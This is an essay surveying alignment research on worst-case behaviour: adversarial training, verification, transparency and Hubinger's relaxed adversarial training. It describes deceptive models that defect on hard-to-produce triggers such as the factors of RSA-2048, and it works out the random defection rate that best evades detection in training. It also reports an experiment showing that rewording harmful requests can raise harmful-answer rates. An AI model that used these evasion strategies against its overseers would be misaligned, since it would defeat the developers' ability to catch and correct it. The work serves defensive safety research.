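In February 2018, Christiano described three ways to improve worst-case behaviour: adversarial training, verification and transparency. He wrote as an outsider to all three fields and claimed no new ideas. He thought the difficulty of ensuring good worst-case behaviour was one of the most likely reasons that alignment might prove impossible for AI built with roughly existing methods. He hoped to use an overseer much smarter than the model, which could plausibly recognise a malign failure by looking at an input and the model's output. Developers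 would then aim for a model that never gives an output the overseer would judge catastrophic.

In *adversarial training*, a second system, the adversary, searches for inputs on which the model fails catastrophically, and the developers train the model on the inputs it finds. If the search finds none, the developers hope that no such inputs exist.

A search for failures may always have stopped too early. Christiano supposes that finding the Nth failure takes 2<sup>N</sup> seconds, so the 24th takes about 194 days and the 25th over a year. If using the finished model amounts to a thousand times as much searching as a one-year test, it will expose about ten failures that the test missed. The world is far more complicated than any training procedure, so some gap seems inevitable if failures turn up in the same way in testing and in use.

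Most of his remedies therefore make it easier for the adversary to trigger a failure than for events in the world to trigger one. The adversary could examine the model's internals for clues, or alter some of its internal values instead of working only through inputs. The developers would have to limit such alterations, since an adversary with complete control could make any model do anything. They could redesign the inputs so that they are easier to fake. They could also count it as a failure if the model merely thinks in a way that looks as if it could lead to catastrophe in other circumstances. Finally, they could amplify the adversary. Shah likewise wanted an adversary more capable than the agent it tests.

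Amplification helps in another way, which Christiano explained in the discussion of Zhu's FAQ. Finding bad inputs is itself a task, and the overseer needs to do it well only on average. If the overseer fails at 10 per cent of its attempts to test model B, those tests are wasted, but B doesn't necessarily fail on 10 per cent of its inputs, and the overseer can keep testing it. Average competence at testing could therefore yield a worst-case guarantee about B, but only if repeated attempts have a fair chance of finding any failure that exists.

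One reader objected to all three techniques when Christiano's essay appeared on the AI Alignment Forum. The reader thought that in adversarial training, an adversary with enough extra information might well find every kind of failure, but nobody would *know* it had done so. Christiano's replies there addressed the other two techniques. The objection is strong because a developer deciding whether to deploy a model needs an argument that the search was complete, not just the evidence that it found no failures.

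### Proving that there are none

*Verification* replaces the search with a proof that no input produces bad behaviour. One method runs the model on a whole range of inputs at once. Take a toy network that receives a number x between 0 and 2 and outputs

y = 3a − 2b, with a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x − 1).

Over that range a lies between 0 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, so y must lie between −2 and 6. If catastrophe means an output above 7, this calculation rules it out for infinitely many inputs. But the calculation ignores that a and b rise together, which limits y to a maximum of 4. If catastrophe means an output above 5, the network is safe and this calculation still can't prove it. Verification therefore works best when a model satisfies the requirement by a wide margin, and Christiano hoped that developers could train models to do so.

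Such calculations are far harder for large networks. Christiano thought the lack of a specification was a greater threat, because nobody can write a formula for "catastrophic". He made three suggestions but found none of them satisfactory alone.

One option is to use a slow model of the overseer as the specification. Developers would still have to trust the slow model, but it can be as slow as they like because they don't need it once the fast model is in use.

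Another uses amplification to carry trust from round to round:

1. Obtain a trusted model of the person, at least for a limited range of questions.
2. Amplify it. With a trusted program in place of the person, the whole overseer is a program that the developers trust, and it can serve as a specification.
3. Train a faster model, and verify that on no input does it do anything this specification would reject.
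4. Amplify the verified model to get the next specification, and repeat.

This repeats the inductive argument but replaces its assumption about distillation with a proof. The first trusted model remains a problem. Christiano suggested starting with narrow questions or weak models, for which guarantees are more feasible, or replacing the person with a simple, explicit core of reasoning. Another participant in the FAQ discussion worried that an overseer that performs well on average could miss an obscure kind of bad optimisation in the model it checks. Christiano conceded that this might affect the inductive use of verification.

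Christiano's remaining suggestion does not require a specification. The most direct proof that an adversary must fail is a list of every possible input with the model's harmless response to each, which is impossibly long. A much shorter proof can cover every input if the adversary may also use looser attacks, such as a range of numbers in place of a single number, or a description in place of a concrete input, which he later called a pseudo-input. Developers would need a way to judge the model's behaviour on these looser attacks, and the resulting assurance would be partly statistical.

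The forum reader thought verification might transfer guarantees between models in theory but would take a great deal of computation in practice, because most methods assume unlimited, fast access to the specification, and here each consultation means running a whole team of models. Christiano answered that if the specification takes somewhat more computation to run than the model, verification should take somewhat more too. The reader then raised a better objection, that a worst-case guarantee might need orders of magnitude more consultations than training does, and that the ratio would grow with the complexity of the environment. Christiano replied that this need not be so if the property is easy to satisfy and the task is hard. For example, the property might hold for a random network, or for some network close to any given one, while the task uses nearly all the model's capacity. The reader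 agreed that the amount of computation was not a clear obstruction. That seems right, though it is still unclear whether any property that easy to satisfy would be strong enough to meet condition 1.

### Looking at the parts that training uses

*Transparency* means examining what a model computes as well as what it answers. Christiano imagines aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. After a few generations, every human solves every problem, and the aliens might conclude that humans simply do mathematics when asked. If the aliens could read the humans' thoughts, they might find that humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they saw a chance to escape.

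He had a specific reason to think that transparency would work better against malign failures than against failures in general:

1. A malign failure requires intelligence, because the model has to do something harmful competently.
2. In a model trained by gradient descent, intelligence comes only from adjustments that improved its performance on training inputs.
3. A part of the model that never does anything on those inputs receives no useful adjustment, so it can't be intelligent.
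4. Any malign failure must therefore use parts of the model that are active in training, under conditions that make them behave badly.

Overseers would then not need to understand everything the model might do. They could watch it on real training data, where the computation that would cause any malign failure is already running. Christiano also thought that, in some sense, the model must be checking during training for the conditions under which it would fail.

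The forum reader took this to assume that models generalise poorly beyond their training data, and doubted that this would be true of general intelligence. Christiano said he was not assuming that. He explained that a model can behave intelligently on entirely new inputs, but will do so using parts that had a function during training. The reader accepted this and pointed to the phrase that had caused the misunderstanding.

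Read that way, the argument is persuasive about where to look. The locker model's exception needs no intelligence, so it may leave no trace on ordinary puzzles. But a model that falsified transit budgets would need its ability to plan and its knowledge of people. It would also use both every day in honest work, so finding them doesn't show that the model is dangerous. An overseer has to find what would make the model use them for a different purpose, which could be small and might not even be a check that the model is running. The cleaning robot with the mistaken belief about dirt isn't watching for an opportunity, but it would become harmful if it learned a particular fact. Christiano warned that the whole discussion was "extremely subtle" and easy to get wrong.

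The reader's main objection was that transparency adds safety without giving a guarantee, since nobody can be sure that the tools reveal every failure in a form people can understand. Christiano was already cautious about this. He thought that understanding what a model is thinking probably requires being much smarter than the model, so he relied on amplification to keep the overseer ahead. He also warned against routinely training away whatever the tools reveal, because doing so repeatedly could leave only the failures people can't understand. He thought developers who were at all unsure of their methods should treat even one potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

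### The hidden one per cent

Zhu, who wrote the FAQ, made the most detailed challenge to this programme in a comment listed in *All of zhukeepa's Comments + Replies*. Christiano expected small departures from corrigibility to correct themselves. Zhu suspected that training would much more easily produce agents that only *seem* corrigible, behaving well until they have a chance to defect successfully (a *treacherous turn*). He thought things might be fine if the overseer could reliably detect bad reasoning inside the agent, but not if it could only inspect the agent's stated justifications.

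He listed six assumptions behind this suspicion. One involves *timeless decision theory* (TDT), under which an agent chooses as if it were deciding for every agent that reasons the same way. Under the usual alternative, *causal decision theory*, an agent considers only the effects of its own choice.

| Assumption | Christiano's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Beyond some level of ability, distilled agents in effect maximise short-term reward from the overseer. | This description fits any agent with consistent preferences, so it probably applies very early in training. |
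| 2. If they reason by TDT, they will in effect optimise for their users' long-term instrumental preferences, because that policy raises the short-term reward they expect. | This doesn't follow. Training selects against a policy that uses TDT to raise its own future reward. |
| 3. Agents that maximise future reward are hopelessly incorrigible. | An agent that only pretends to be aligned is certainly incorrigible, but TDT adds nothing to the problem. |
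| 4. Such agents could spend 99 per cent of their thought doing what a corrigible agent would do, and 1 per cent working out whether and how to defect. | Yes. This is always the threat that these techniques have to meet. |
| 5. There are so many ways to hide the 1 per cent that only a complete understanding of the agent's internals would reveal it. | No. |
| 6. Nothing like current transparency tools can give that understanding. | He gave no separate answer. |

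The percentages are illustrative. Christiano conceded that an agent might use TDT if it gave the same answers as causal decision theory throughout training, or might learn to use it while looking nice. For his purposes, this was the same as an agent with some unrelated goal waiting for a chance to pursue it. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the decision theory, and they really disagreed only about the fifth assumption.

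He argued against it on the grounds that overseers have several ways to catch the 1 per cent of its thinking that an agent might use to decide whether to defect, and that any of them, alone or combined, might be enough. The adversary could try a very broad range of situations, including everything anyone can foresee in the near future. It could also share parameters with the agent, which might let it use that same thinking to work out which situations would make the agent defect. Verification could cover whole ranges of inputs at once. Transparency tools could look for the question "should I defect now?" or, if the agent were working to disguise that question, for signs of the disguising.

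Zhu still objected that adversarial training makes it harder for the 1 per cent to tell a test from the real thing, but does little to stop it from trying very cautiously and usually failing. He added that transparency does nothing about thoughts it can't detect. He also asked whether gradient descent would favour an agent that puts all its thought into its work over one that wastes 1 per cent. Christiano didn't think this would make bad behaviour unlikely by itself, but thought it might help, because pressure against waste would strengthen the link between malign failures and the parts that training uses.

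He then gave the criterion that any input on which a model would behave badly should be much more likely to turn up in adversarial training than in deployment. How good the adversary has to be depends on how strongly training tends to produce malign models.

A simple calculation shows how much that tendency matters. Let p be the chance that training produces a defector, and a the chance that the adversary exposes a defector when there is one. Suppose the developers discard any model that fails and train a new one from scratch. The chance that a model which passes is a defector is then

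p(1 − a) / ( p(1 − a) + 1 − p ).

Suppose the adversary has a 99 per cent chance of finding a failure if the model has one (a = 0.99). If the prior probability that the model has one is 50 per cent (p = 0.5), a model that passes the search still has about a 1 per cent chance of failing on some input. If the prior is 99.9 per cent (p = 0.999) and the adversary is the same, that chance is 91 per cent. The developers would do worse still if they trained the failing model on its failures and this taught it to recognise tests.

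Meeting the criterion requires giving the adversary some advantage over the world. Christiano suggested that it could set the model's internal values arbitrarily, work backwards through the network from a bad output, or look for an input that prompts just a remotely suspicious thought. It could also place the model in the middle of a malicious scheme that the model had supposedly begun, and check whether it shuts the scheme down at once. A model waiting for the perfect moment might never begin such a scheme in a test, but to pass this test it would also have to remember to abandon one. These advantages matter most for triggers that a model can easily recognise but nobody can produce, such as the factors of a very large number.

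Christiano complained that Zhu was setting "a vague intuitive appeal" against a universal claim, and he was right about the logic. To show that *only* complete understanding would work, Zhu needed to rule out every partial method, but he had no argument against several of them and said he hadn't understood the account of verification well enough to comment. But Christiano had only shown that the fifth assumption was unproven. He described what a successful adversary would have to achieve and several ways it might do so, without showing that any of them would work on a model capable of defecting. For example, looking for the disguise instead of the thought helps only if the disguise is easier to find. Zhu's argument still leaves a narrower doubt about whether the overseer's advantage can be large enough, which depends on facts about trained networks that neither of them had.

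## Pseudo-inputs: descriptions in place of inputs

Christiano wanted his adversary to have an advantage over the world, and he gave a simple case where an ordinary adversary has none. The organisers of the RSA Factoring Challenge released RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, as a puzzle. Nobody has published the two primes. Suppose a model looks for them in every input, misbehaves if it finds them, and otherwise behaves perfectly.

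The model only has to multiply two numbers and compare the result with RSA-2048, which is far easier than finding the numbers. Similarly, most people can confirm that 83 × 97 is 8,051 much faster than they can split 8,051 into primes. So an adversary could read the model's internals, understand the rule completely, and still be unable to write down one input that triggers it. The adversary would know that such inputs exist, since mathematicians can tell that RSA-2048 isn't prime without factoring it.

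The trigger may still appear after deployment. Hubinger thought that somebody would probably publish the factors eventually, and people have factored smaller numbers from the challenge. Scientific American reports that Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, has factored RSA-260, which has 260 digits.

Christiano called the example silly, but *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* treats it as one instance of *conditional defection*, in which a deceptive model misbehaves only when its input meets some condition. Any condition works if it is easier to check than to produce. For example, a model trained on web text could misbehave only if the year is 2030. If the model infers the year from the news in the text, an adversary can't trigger the misbehavior just by typing "2030" at the top of a page. The adversary would also have to invent several years of convincing news.

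The condition could also be that the input contains a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Nobody knows whether such a proof exists, so the adversary can't even show that a bad input exists. The same is true if the input must be a text whose SHA-512 hash (a 512-bit fingerprint) is all zeroes. Cryptographers expect such texts to exist but can't prove it.

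Commenters in an online discussion of the RSA example considered letting the adversary make limited changes to the model's internals. If the RSA rule occupies an identifiable part of the network, a small change might turn "misbehave if the factors are present" into "misbehave". But a similar change could make a safe model look dangerous, for instance if part of the network predicts what a hostile opponent would do. The rule could also be so well disguised that no small change exposes it, and checking whether two circuits compute the same function is computationally hard in general.

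### Relaxing the adversary's task

In 2019 Christiano proposed letting the adversary supply a description of an input, called a *pseudo-input*, instead of the input itself. An adversary that can't factor RSA-2048 can still write "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The overseer then judges how the model would behave on such an input, without having one to test. With the RSA model, the overseer might find the part of the network that multiplies numbers and compares the product with RSA-2048, and then trace what would happen if the comparison succeeded.

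Christiano set two requirements for pseudo-inputs:

1. It is still easy enough for the model to behave acceptably on all of them.
2. If the model behaves unacceptably on any of them, the adversary can easily find one.

Allowing more kinds of description makes requirement 2 easier to meet but requirement 1 harder. Christiano would allow "an input that contains X" but not "a distribution over inputs that would cause the agent to want to kill everyone". The second description already includes the failure, so even a perfectly safe model would fail on it, and training could not eliminate the penalty by making the model safe.

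The wording of a description doesn't determine which kind it is. For example, "an input that contains an argument that would persuade the model to do harm" is worded like a permitted description, but its content is forbidden. Somebody would have to define the boundary, and Hubinger doubted that there was a natural way to do it.

Verification involves the same trade-off. The range calculation for the toy network in the previous section amounts to letting an adversary choose the intermediate values a and b separately, although any real input determines both together. If this adversary can't cause a catastrophe, no real input can, so checking two short ranges replaces checking an endless list of cases. But the check can raise false alarms, because the adversary can "break" a safe network with a combination of values that never occurs.

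Christiano saw other proof methods the same way. Some let the adversary attack with a mathematical object that only resembles a probability distribution over inputs. Others let it attack an extrapolation of the model instead of the model itself. A pseudo-input is also a looser attack, but it is written in words. An overseer has to judge what it can achieve, whereas verification methods calculate this, so a search that turns up nothing is evidence of safety but not proof.

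### The penalty

Hubinger's version starts with a set X of states the model can encounter, including any question somebody might ask it, and a set A of actions it can take. The model M assigns an action to each state. Amplification turns M into the stronger system Amp(M). X<sub>pseudo</sub> is the set of permitted pseudo-inputs, and α is one of them.

The adversary is the overseer answering a particular question:

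Adv(M) = Amp(M)( *on which pseudo-input is M especially likely to act unacceptably?* )

The checker is the overseer answering another, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

C(M, α) = Amp(M)( *is M unacceptable on α?* )

The penalty puts the first answer into the second question:

L<sub>M</sub> = C(M, Adv(M)).

A reader pointed out that Adv(M) is supposed to be a pseudo-input, but Amp(M) produces actions. Hubinger replied that the actions are text, so one can serve as the description. For the RSA model, the adversary should output "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and the checker should output 1. That identifies a failure for training to correct, even though nobody has seen it happen.

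Hubinger was not satisfied with this penalty. It depends on keeping descriptions like Christiano's forbidden one out of X<sub>pseudo</sub>. It also treats all pseudo-inputs alike, although developers care far more about those that are likely to come up. He therefore made α a *predicate*, a condition that is either true or false of each input x, and replaced the checker's yes or no with two probabilities. With D′ for the deployment distribution and α = Adv(M), the new penalty is

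L<sub>M</sub> = P<sub>M</sub>( α(x) | x∼D′ ) · P<sub>M</sub>( C(M, x) | α(x), x∼D′ ).

The first factor is the probability that a deployment input fits the description. The second is the probability that M acts unacceptably on such an input, where C(M, x) now refers to a concrete input x. The subscript in P<sub>M</sub> means that Amp(M) estimates both probabilities, which raises the separate problem of whether a system built from M can be trusted to judge M.

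Some of these questions depend on unknown mathematical facts, for which probabilities are not in general well defined. Hubinger suggests asking instead for the price at which the overseer would expect to break even on a contract that pays $1 if A and B are both true and refunds the buyer if B is false. If that price is 90 cents, then 0.9 is used as the probability of A given B.

As an example, take a model that will fail on 11 of every 10 million inputs in deployment (all the figures are invented). Ten of the 10 million contain the factors of RSA-2048, and the model fails on nine of those. Another 200,000 concern public budgets, and the model fails on two. No input belongs to both groups. If the overseer estimates everything correctly, the penalties are:

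| Pseudo-input α | Inputs that fit, per 10 million | P(α) | P(failure given α) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the factors of RSA-2048 | 10 | 0.000001 | 0.9 | 0.0000009 |
| Concerns a public budget | 200,000 | 0.02 | 0.00001 | 0.0000002 |
| Any input at all | 10,000,000 | 1 | 0.0000011 | 0.0000011 |
| An input on which M fails | 11 | 0.0000011 | 1 | 0.0000011 |

The RSA inputs are 20,000 times rarer than the budget questions but get the larger penalty, because the model almost always fails on them.

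Descriptions of the forbidden kind, such as "an input that would make M kill everyone", are now much less of a problem. For a safe model, the second factor is still 1, but the first is practically zero, so the product is too. Hubinger hoped that a good enough estimate of what deployment will contain would serve the same purpose as Christiano's restrictions on X<sub>pseudo</sub>.

These probabilities are per input, so the risk over a whole deployment also depends on how many inputs the model receives. Hubinger gives a variant for a deployment with a definite set of inputs, but its second factor is wrong. That factor is the probability that some input in the set satisfies "if α(x), then M is unacceptable on x". In ordinary logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so any input that doesn't fit α satisfies this one. The factor would therefore be close to 1 for almost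 every model, however safe. It should be the probability that M is unacceptable on some input that fits α, given that the set contains such an input.

### What the adversary adds

By the definition of conditional probability, the two factors multiply to a joint probability:

P(α) · P(failure | α) = P(α and failure) ≤ P(failure).

The penalty for a pseudo-input therefore cannot exceed the total chance of failure, and the pseudo-input "any input at all" reaches that maximum. If the overseer's estimates were perfect, the adversary would not need to search for any other pseudo-input.

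Hubinger presents the largest such product as an approximation to the total chance of failure. In a footnote, he says that the approximation is exact if and only if some pseudo-input picks out precisely the inputs on which M fails. A reader pointed out that such a pseudo-input is sufficient but not necessary, as the always-true description shows. The approximation is exact if and only if some available pseudo-input covers every failure that has any chance of occurring, and that pseudo-input may also cover harmless inputs.

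The total is the average penalty from the previous section, with the deployment distribution in place of the training distribution. This is an improvement when the two differ. Under the old penalty, the locker model that goes wrong on one tidy pattern was penalised almost nothing. If the overseer correctly predicts that somebody will use that pattern in every hundredth puzzle, the new penalty is 0.01. But unlike Christiano's requirement, the new penalty doesn't require acceptable behaviour on every input. A failure on an input that the overseer thinks almost impossible in deployment adds almost nothing to the penalty, however terrible the failure would be. Hubinger acknowledges part of this, noting that some unacceptable actions matter more than others and that an expected value could replace the probability.

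Another reader asked why Hubinger split the joint probability at all. He answered that the split allows for an adversary. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* considers the alternative of asking the overseer directly how likely M is to fail in deployment. Hubinger gives two reasons for keeping the adversary. It adds information, because the designer is telling the system to look for failures and present them in a form the overseer can easily check. It also provides an extra training signal, because the adversary can be rewarded for how well it does. He adds that an overseer asked the direct question might split it the same way without being told to.

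Both reasons concern imperfect estimates. Suppose the overseer in the example never thinks of RSA-2048. When asked directly for the total risk, it notices only the budget failures and estimates 2 in 10 million. Once the adversary mentions the factors of RSA-2048, the overseer examines how the model handles large numbers and estimates 9 in 10 million for that description alone. The true total is still 11 in 10 million, but the penalty is now much closer to it because the overseer notices more of the risk.

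An adversary that searches for high estimates will also find the descriptions on which the overseer is too pessimistic. If the overseer wrongly suspects a safe model of misbehaving in 2030, the adversary will describe inputs from 2030 every time. These are the same false alarms that arise in verification, and enough of them would violate Christiano's first requirement.

Hubinger proposes rewarding the adversary only for raising the second factor, the chance of failure given α. The easiest way to do that is to answer "an input on which M fails", which raises the chance to 1 but gives the overseer no information. If the reward is the whole product instead, "any input at all" scores as well as the most informative answer. With either reward, the designer has to restrict what the adversary may say, so training the adversary still requires the limits on X<sub>pseudo</sub> that the probabilities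 were meant to replace.

Christiano called implementing a good adversary the "most fundamental obstruction" to his plan. Hubinger observes that his own version moves much of this difficulty to the probability estimates. The adversary may propose an uninformative α, but then the overseer has to discover everything about the failure by itself.

A reader thought the adversary still had the harder job, since it must propose a dangerous situation in advance while the model only has to recognise one when it arrives. The reader's partial answer was that a model waiting for a trigger must already contain some representation of it, so an adversary with enough access to the model's internals could copy that description instead of inventing one. This works for the RSA model but not for a model that represents no trigger, such as the cleaning robot that behaves well only because it represents dirt as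 vanishing when swept up.

The adversary could also be a separate system, although its developers would then need some assurance that the adversary itself behaves acceptably. Hubinger suggests giving it a job too narrow for it to learn complicated deception, such as proving theorems of the form

α → there is some x in X on which M is unacceptable.

The designer would reward the adversary for choosing assumptions α that the overseer thinks likely. This avoids the difficulty with the Riemann hypothesis. The adversary can show that if a proof of the hypothesis exists, then some input makes the model misbehave, and the overseer can estimate how likely it is that such a proof exists. This kind of theorem doesn't establish how often the bad input would come up in deployment, so it is closer to Christiano's original standard than to the probabilistic penalty. Proving it also requires a definition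 of "unacceptable" precise enough for a theorem prover, which is the specification that verification lacked.

### When the prediction changes the outcome

The penalty depends on a prediction of what will happen in deployment, but it also affects what happens there, because training changes the model and the finished model influences which inputs it receives. For instance, people ask different questions of a model that is good at budgets, and a widely used model can change the world that its inputs describe. One reader feared that this makes the adversary's task circular. If the adversary proposes a pseudo-input, training will predictably deal with the problem, so the problem becomes less likely in deployment and the pseudo-input no longer seems worth proposing. But if the adversary doesn't propose it, training leaves the problem in place, and the pseudo-input becomes worth proposing again.

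A stable solution would be a prediction that remains true after training has responded to it. Suppose the model would fail on 9 inputs in 10 million if training did nothing about it, and that each unit of predicted risk leads training to remove one unit of actual risk:

actual risk = 9 − predicted risk.

A prediction of 9 brings the actual risk down to 0, and a prediction of 0 leaves it at 9. An overseer that keeps revising its prediction to match the latest result will alternate between the two forever. The only prediction that comes true is 4.5, but the model then still fails half as often as it would have without the penalty. There may also be no prediction that comes true. If training removes the failure entirely when the predicted risk is above 1 and otherwise does nothing, any prediction above 1 leads to an actual risk of 0, and any other prediction leads to 9.

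The reader suggested several solutions. The overseer could inspect the proposed pseudo-inputs themselves, since a bizarre proposal may reflect a prediction that the world will be bizarre after deployment. Alternatively, everything after the present moment could count as deployment, including the rest of training. The reader also said that Hubinger had come to prefer a version that skips pseudo-inputs and checks directly for a property such as myopia, which would avoid the problem altogether.

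The simplest fix is to ask what would happen if training stopped now and the developers deployed the current model. That model is fixed, so the answer can't change it, which removes the circularity. The reader wondered whether Hubinger had meant this. That reading would fit his notation, in which the penalty L<sub>M</sub> is specific to a particular M. However, the overseer then has to imagine the deployment of a half-trained model that nobody would deploy, and it is unclear whether this is harder than predicting the real deployment.

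Even with this repair, training could keep removing one failure only for an earlier one to return. Ordinary adversarial training carries a similar risk. Christiano had already warned that it might converge slowly or not at all, but he thought an adversary that misses failures was much more likely to ruin the approach.

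## Rare failures, random defection and other hard cases

A pseudo-input points the overseer to a class of inputs, but some failures don't belong to any class that an adversary could usefully describe. A model might misbehave on one question in a million for no identifiable reason. This problem, *random unacceptability*, is the first of several hard cases in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, where Hubinger asks how much developers can infer about deployment from the absence of failures in training.

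### Accidents at a constant rate

Hubinger assumes that the model behaves acceptably with the same probability p at every step, independently of the other steps. Training lasts n steps and deployment lasts m. The developers know only that all n training steps were acceptable, so he starts from a uniform prior, under which all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely.

For a given p, the chance of k acceptable steps in a row is p<sup>k</sup>. Averaged over the uniform prior, it is

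∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> p<sup>k</sup> dp = 1/(k + 1).

So the chance of clean training is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of clean training followed by clean deployment is 1/(m + n + 1). Dividing one by the other gives the chance of clean deployment after clean training, (n + 1)/(m + n + 1). The chance of at least one failure in deployment is therefore

m / (m + n + 1).

This is almost exactly one half if deployment is as long as training, just under 1 per cent if it is a hundredth as long, and about 99 per cent if it is a hundred times as long. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query widely used language models billions of times a day, so these models are probably closer to the last case.

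Hubinger calls the uniform prior conservative. It gives real weight to the possibility that a model fails half the time, and developers may have good reason to expect a much lower rate. But that reason has to come from something other than the n clean steps. Continuing to train the model while people use it doesn't help either, because the m steps are by definition those in which nobody can undo a failure.

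### A deceptive model that defects at random

The RSA model of the previous section waits for a trigger. A deceptive model that can't tell training from deployment has no trigger to wait for, but it can still defect at random, rarely enough that it has a fair chance of getting through training. Here p is the model's own choice. Hubinger supposes that the model gains one unit of utility if it defects at least once in deployment and nothing otherwise. A defection during training exposes it, so it maximises

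p<sup>n</sup> (1 − p<sup>m</sup>),

the chance of n acceptable steps followed by at least one defection in the next m. Setting the derivative to zero gives n p<sup>n−1</sup> = (m + n) p<sup>m+n−1</sup>, and so

p<sup>m</sup> = n / (m + n).

If the model survives training, it therefore defects in deployment with probability 1 − p<sup>m</sup> = m/(m + n).

If training and deployment each last a million steps, the model's best policy is to defect at random about once in 1.4 million steps. It then has a 50 per cent chance of surviving training and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance of defecting in deployment, so it succeeds 25 per cent of the time. If deployment lasts only 10,000 steps, the best policy is to defect about once in a million steps. The model then survives training 37 per cent of the time and, if it does, has a 0.99 per cent chance of defecting in deployment, so it succeeds about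 0.37 per cent of the time.

No other constant rate does better, so these products are upper limits that don't depend on any prior. But they apply only to a single attempt. If the developers discard each model they catch and train another until one passes, and training always produces this kind of model, the relevant figure is m/(m + n).

This is almost the same as the formula for accidents, m/(m + n + 1). In both cases the evidence from training enters as p<sup>n</sup>, so a failure rate far above 1/n would very likely be noticed. If deployment is short, a deceptive model does best at a rate close to 1/n, because a higher rate would probably expose it and a lower one would give it fewer chances to defect. The extra 1 comes from the uniform prior, which has the same effect as one more acceptable training step. Hubinger also notes that a maximum-likelihood version of the accident calculation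 gives exactly m/(m + n), but his version maximises the same expression as the deceptive model, so the match isn't separate confirmation.

So a deceptive model gains almost nothing from its intelligence if it cannot tell training from deployment. Independence is therefore very valuable to developers, if they can achieve it.

### When disaster takes several failures

Some systems can survive one failure. For example, a bank might release a large payment only after two approvals. Let ε be the chance of at least one failure in deployment, and suppose that disaster takes d failures. From numerical experiments, Hubinger found that the chance of disaster is roughly

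- ε<sup>d</sup> if the failures can fall anywhere in deployment;
- ε<sup>d</sup>/m<sup>d−1</sup> if they have to be consecutive.

The formula for failures anywhere is easy to check. Write r = 1 − p for the failure rate. After n clean steps, the likelihood (1 − r)<sup>n</sup> is close to e<sup>−nr</sup>, so r has approximately an exponential distribution with density n e<sup>−nr</sup>. For a given small r, the number K of failures in m steps approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean mr. Averaging over r gives

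P(K = k) = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> n e<sup>−nr</sup> · e<sup>−mr</sup> (mr)<sup>k</sup>/k! dr = n/(m + n) · (m/(m + n))<sup>k</sup>.

Adding up the terms from k = d onwards gives

P(K ≥ d) = (m/(m + n))<sup>d</sup>.

Setting d = 1 gives ε = m/(m + n), so in this approximation the chance of d or more failures is exactly ε<sup>d</sup>.

A run of d consecutive failures could start at about m places, and the probability of one starting at any given place is r<sup>d</sup>. The average of r<sup>d</sup> is d!/n<sup>d</sup>, so the chance of disaster is about m·d!/n<sup>d</sup>. When m is much smaller than n, this is Hubinger's formula multiplied by d!. His footnote gives more exact versions of both formulas, with correction factors that also grow with d.

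With a million training steps and 10,000 deployment steps, ε is about 1 per cent. The chance of two failures anywhere is then about 1 in 10,000, and the chance of two in a row is about 1 in 50 million. A deceptive model that knows it needs two defections defects at a rate of about 2/n. If it survives training, this raises the risk from ε² for accidental failures to about 2ε². Requiring a second failure still reduces the risk greatly.

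### Why independence is the weak point

Real failures often have a common cause. A model that misreads the units in one row of a spreadsheet will probably misread them in the next row too, so two consecutive failures may be almost as likely as one. In the bank example, the second approval adds little protection if the same model gives both.

The more serious problem is the assumption that p is the same in training and deployment. Hubinger thinks guaranteeing this would seem to require no detectable difference between the two distributions. For example, a billion clean steps from the RSA model are evidence only about inputs without the factors.

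Even without a deliberate trigger, a small change in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues took 309 harmful requests, had a language model reword each one 25 times while keeping roughly the same meaning, and estimated how often several other models would give a harmful answer. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For the worst of the 25 rewordings, which asked for the "leading method", the chance was 28 per cent. The lower figure is far too small to confirm with the 10,000 direct samples per request that they used as a check elsewhere, and picking the worst rewording exaggerates the contrast. But across the whole set, rewording often changed the estimates by several orders of magnitude. Millions of harmless answers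 to one wording may therefore be weak evidence that a model will answer another wording safely.

Independence also concerns only how often a model fails, not which inputs it fails on. Suppose a model defects on one question in a million, but only on questions that involve a large transfer of money, which make up one in 10,000 (invented figures). It then defects on 1 per cent of those questions. Hubinger warns that a deceptive model may concentrate its defections on the inputs it considers important, which could also be the inputs where defection does most harm.

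He suggests using the model only on inputs that it would expect to see in training, or training it to "forget" what it knows about the differences. Both ideas require access to the model's expectations, and at best they restore the average-case guarantee. He also considers running several models and acting only when they all agree, so that a single good one can block a harmful output. If each of three models has a 10 per cent chance of being bad, the chance that all three are bad is 0.1 per cent when their flaws are independent, but it could be as high as 10 per cent if they all learned the same flaw from the same training process.

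### Failures without a fixed rate

In the remaining cases, a clean record can mislead even when nobody has planned a trigger.

A model may contain a learning process of its own. Suppose a city gives a distilled model its records of past transit projects and asks for a cost forecast. The model works out a forecasting rule from those records. If they include officials' ratings of earlier forecasts, the model may learn a rule that predicts what officials like to hear. The developers might have good evidence that the model is trying to learn well, but that evidence doesn't cover the rule it has just learned. The safety guarantee has to extend from the training process to whatever the trained model learns later. A deceptive model could also exploit this gap by biasing its internal search towards policies that share its goals.

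Hubinger's theoretical illustration is a counterexample in which a minimal circuit, the smallest one that performs a given task, is deceptive. Such circuits might be expected to be safe because a hidden agenda would use up components that contribute nothing to the task. In the counterexample, the task covers so many environments that storing a learning procedure takes less space than storing a policy for each one. If this procedure finds a deceptive policy in some environment, the smallest circuit for the task will produce deceptive behaviour, even though it has no wasted parts. Because the argument depends on both of these conditions, it shows that smallness doesn't guarantee safety, but it doesn't show that small circuits are usually dangerous.

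Suboptimality alignment lasts only as long as the mistake behind it. For example, a model might behave well because it wrongly believes that somebody reviews every answer it gives. In deployment, it learns from a staff manual that reviewers check one answer in a thousand. Its failure rate was zero before that and may be high afterwards, so there was no constant p to estimate. The overseer has to consider what the model would do after learning more or thinking for longer. An opponent, including another AI system, might work out which fact would change the model's behaviour and supply it.

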